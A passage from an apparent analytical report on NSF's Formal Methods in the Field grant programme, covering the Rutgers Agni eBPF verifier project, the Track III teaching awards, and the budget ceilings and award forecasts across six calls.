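Linux has a mechanism called eBPF that lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs can, for example, process network traffic quickly. A faulty one could do serious damage, so the eBPF verifier checks each program before the kernel loads it. But the verifier itself has bugs. *Formally Verified Sandboxing for Packet-Processing Programs* (Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2024) lists the risks from these bugs as denial of service and privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains powers they should not have.

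Their team at Rutgers University built a tool called Agni to check the verifier. The verifier tracks the range of values that each quantity in a program could take, rather than trying the program on every input. Suppose x is between 0 and 10, y between 0 and 5, and a program reads the item at position x + y in a table. The verifier's rule for addition should give a range of 0 to 15, so the table needs at least 16 items. If a bug made the rule return 0 to 12, the verifier would accept a table of 13 items, and the program could read past its end.

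A rule for addition, here called add, is sound if it never leaves out a possible result:

for all ranges X and Y, and all x in X and y in Y, x + y is in add(X, Y)

Here "sum" means the machine's result, so the rule must allow for values that wrap around, as in the absolute-value example. According to Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni*, the tool generates such conditions directly from the kernel's source code. Nobody has to translate each new version of the verifier into logic by hand, which matters because Linux changes so often.

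Rutgers University lists a Track II grant of $150,000 for 2024–2026, titled "Formally-Verified eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel". That is the maximum under 24-509 and exceeds the limit in every earlier call, so the team almost certainly applied in February 2024. The users are Linux kernel developers, and Agni now runs as part of the kernel's continuous integration, the automatic tests that developers run on code changes.

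That cannot all be credited to the Track II grant. The same researchers had a Track I grant of $749,356 for 2020–2024, about five times the Track II amount. In November 2024, Narayana and Nagarakatte already reported under the earlier grant that kernel developers were actively using the checks and that Linux had accepted three of the team's contributions. The team also received $50,000 from Facebook in 2019 and a $50,000 gift from the eBPF Foundation for 2024–2025. When Rutgers last updated the page in October 2025, the team had not yet reached its larger goal of proving the entire verifier correct.

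The project also shows that research does not always come before deployment. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier of the Linux Kernel* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2024) describes four years of deploying the team's methods. The verifier has a non-standard way of combining several methods of tracking values, so the team had to invent new techniques to prove it correct. This is close to what Milner meant by concepts that emerge through exposure to application. It also suggests that a deployment grant could lead to new theory, even though the Track II criteria didn't require any.

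### Track III: teaching formal methods

Under Track III, NSF paid for new course material in formal methods, either a whole course or part of a course in another field. For example, a networking lecturer might add a three-week unit in which students prove that no outside traffic can reach a payroll server.

The proposal could again run to seven pages. Its project plan had to cover how the team would spread the material and which new communities it would reach. NSF strongly encouraged teams to work with organisations whose curriculum had little formal-methods teaching, so the networking lecturer would have benefited from a partner at such a college.

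The three special review criteria were:

1. How well does the project plan describe milestones for developing the course material?
2. How well does the plan for spreading it target new communities?
3. Does the team's make-up and track record show education and outreach beyond classroom teaching at its own universities, as well as technical expertise?

NSF mentioned the milestones only in these review criteria, so an applicant who read only the track description could have left them out. Under the third criterion, even an excellent teacher who had never run a summer school, written a widely used textbook or done similar work elsewhere would have needed a partner who had.

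Kosaian and colleagues report that at the November 2024 meeting of FMitF investigators, some of the groups discussing artificial intelligence noted that formal methods were uncommon in undergraduate curricula. These groups wanted more outreach to other fields and better tools, with an emphasis on automation. NSF had created Track III a year earlier, so their comments don't explain its decision, but they suggest that courses in formal methods were still needed.

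FMitF had already paid for some teaching before Track III existed. The 2020 bootcamp grant of $99,830 was just under the Track II limit at the time, although the amount alone does not show which track funded it. Sherman's idea of teaching formal methods to students of scientific computing, presented at the 2024 meeting, would have suited Track III.

The track had little time to have an effect. NSF expected to make two awards a round, or four across the 2024 and 2025 deadlines. The 2026 round probably did not take place.

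### The money in all six calls

Each call gave the maximum total budget and duration for a project, the expected number of awards and the call's overall budget.

| Call | Track I | Track II | Track III | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 18-536 | 8 awards of up to $1,000,000 over 4 years (no separate tracks) | None | None | $8 million |
| NSF 18-596 | 12 of up to $750,000 over 4 years | 10 of up to $100,000 over 18 months | None | $10 million |
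| NSF 19-613 | 12 of up to $750,000 over 4 years | 10 of up to $100,000 over 18 months | None | $10 million |
| NSF 20-613 | 12 of up to $750,000 over 4 years | 10 of up to $100,000 over 18 months | None | $10 million |
| NSF 22-618 | 12 of up to $750,000 over 4 years | 10 of up to $100,000 over 18 months | None | $10 million |
| NSF 24-509 | 9 of up to $1,000,000 over 4 years | 7 of up to $150,000 over 2 years | 2 of up to $250,000 over 3 years | $10.5 million |

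NSF set three annual deadlines in 20-613 but did not say whether the $10 million was for one year or all three. It was probably for one year, because NSF wrote in 24-509 that it was raising the "annual budget" from $10 million.

At the ceilings, the awards expected under 18-596 match its budget exactly:

12 × $750,000 + 10 × $100,000 = $9,000,000 + $1,000,000 = $10,000,000

Those expected under 24-509 come to slightly more than its budget:

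9 × $1,000,000 + 7 × $150,000 + 2 × $250,000 = $9,000,000 + $1,050,000 + $500,000 = $10,550,000

Some projects would ask for less than the maximum, which explains the extra $50,000. The research total is $9 million in both cases, so NSF planned to pay for the higher Track I ceiling by funding nine research projects instead of twelve. The $500,000 added to the budget equals the cost of two full Track III awards. Track II kept about 10% of the money, but for seven projects instead of ten.

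### How the ceilings changed

In the revision notes to 24-509, the last call, NSF described the Track I ceiling as rising from $750,000 to $1,000,000. This restored the ceiling from the first call, after four calls at the lower figure. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2018 and 2024, so $1,000,000 in 2024 bought roughly what $800,000 would have bought in 2018.

NSF had already cut the Track I limit by 25% in the second call, to $750,000, and raised the expected number of research projects from eight to twelve. The cut is easy to miss because the revision notes give the limit as $750,000, "with durations of up to four years (as in NSF 18-536)". A reader could take the words in brackets to cover both the money and the duration, but only the duration was unchanged.

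The revision notes to 24-509 also omit an increase in the Track II ceiling, which was still $100,000 over 18 months in 22-618 and rose to $150,000 over two years in 24-509. An applicant who relied on the notes and an old proposal could have asked for $50,000 and six months less than the rules allowed.

Spread over the full duration of a grant, the new Track II ceiling came to $75,000 a year, up from about $66,700. Track III allowed about $83,300 a year and Track I $250,000. These sums had to cover the whole budget, including university overheads. If overheads added 50% to direct costs, a Track II team would have had $50,000 a year to spend, well short of the cost of a full-time software engineer. The grant could support a student or part of an engineer's time, but a team that wanted to maintain a tool for years would have needed other funding.

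From 24-509 on, Track II and Track III budgets also had to cover travel to the annual investigators' meeting, which at least one PI from each project had to attend. Before then, attendance was optional for Track II.

### Money from outside NSF

In the second call, NSF added a clause allowing other agencies, foundations and organisations to share the cost of projects. After the deadline, an NSF programme director would contact the PIs whose proposals met a partner's requirements. If a PI agreed, the partner could read the proposal, sit in on the review panel's discussion of it and go over the reviews with NSF. NSF alone would review the proposals of PIs who declined.

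NSF would still choose the projects and negotiate the budgets. A partner could decide to co-fund an award only after that, so the clause gave no second chance to proposals that NSF had turned down. But it could have made NSF's budget go further.

NSF repeated the clause in the third call. In the fourth, it wrote that it "may" rather than "will" contact eligible PIs, and it dropped the clause from the last two. NSF named no partner in any of the calls. It had promised to keep a list on the programme's web page, but the archived page doesn't include one, so it is unclear whether anyone took up the offer.

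### Forecasts and actual awards

The budgets and numbers of awards in the calls are all forecasts. In the first call, NSF made them subject to the availability of funds, and from the second on it also made them subject to the quality of the proposals. The forecasts for the eight rounds from 2018 to 2025 total $79 million and 154 awards, assuming that the budgets in 20-613 and 24-509 were annual.

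NSF does not appear to have published the total it awarded. Its archived programme page links to a list of funded projects but gives no sums. The few known grants are close to their ceilings. The two Rutgers projects, for instance, received $749,356 and $150,000. If these were typical, NSF spent close to the maximum per project, but it is hard to tell from a handful of grants how many projects it funded.

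Any total worked out from NSF's award records also has to account for projects shared between universities, because partners that submit separately can each receive their own award. One such award, *Specifying, Synthesizing, and Verifying Heterogeneous Coherence Protocols*, is for $299,700 and is marked as part of a collaborative Track I project. Counting every record as a project would overstate the number of projects and understate their size. A reliable count would first group the records by project title, which NSF told collaborating institutions to keep the same.
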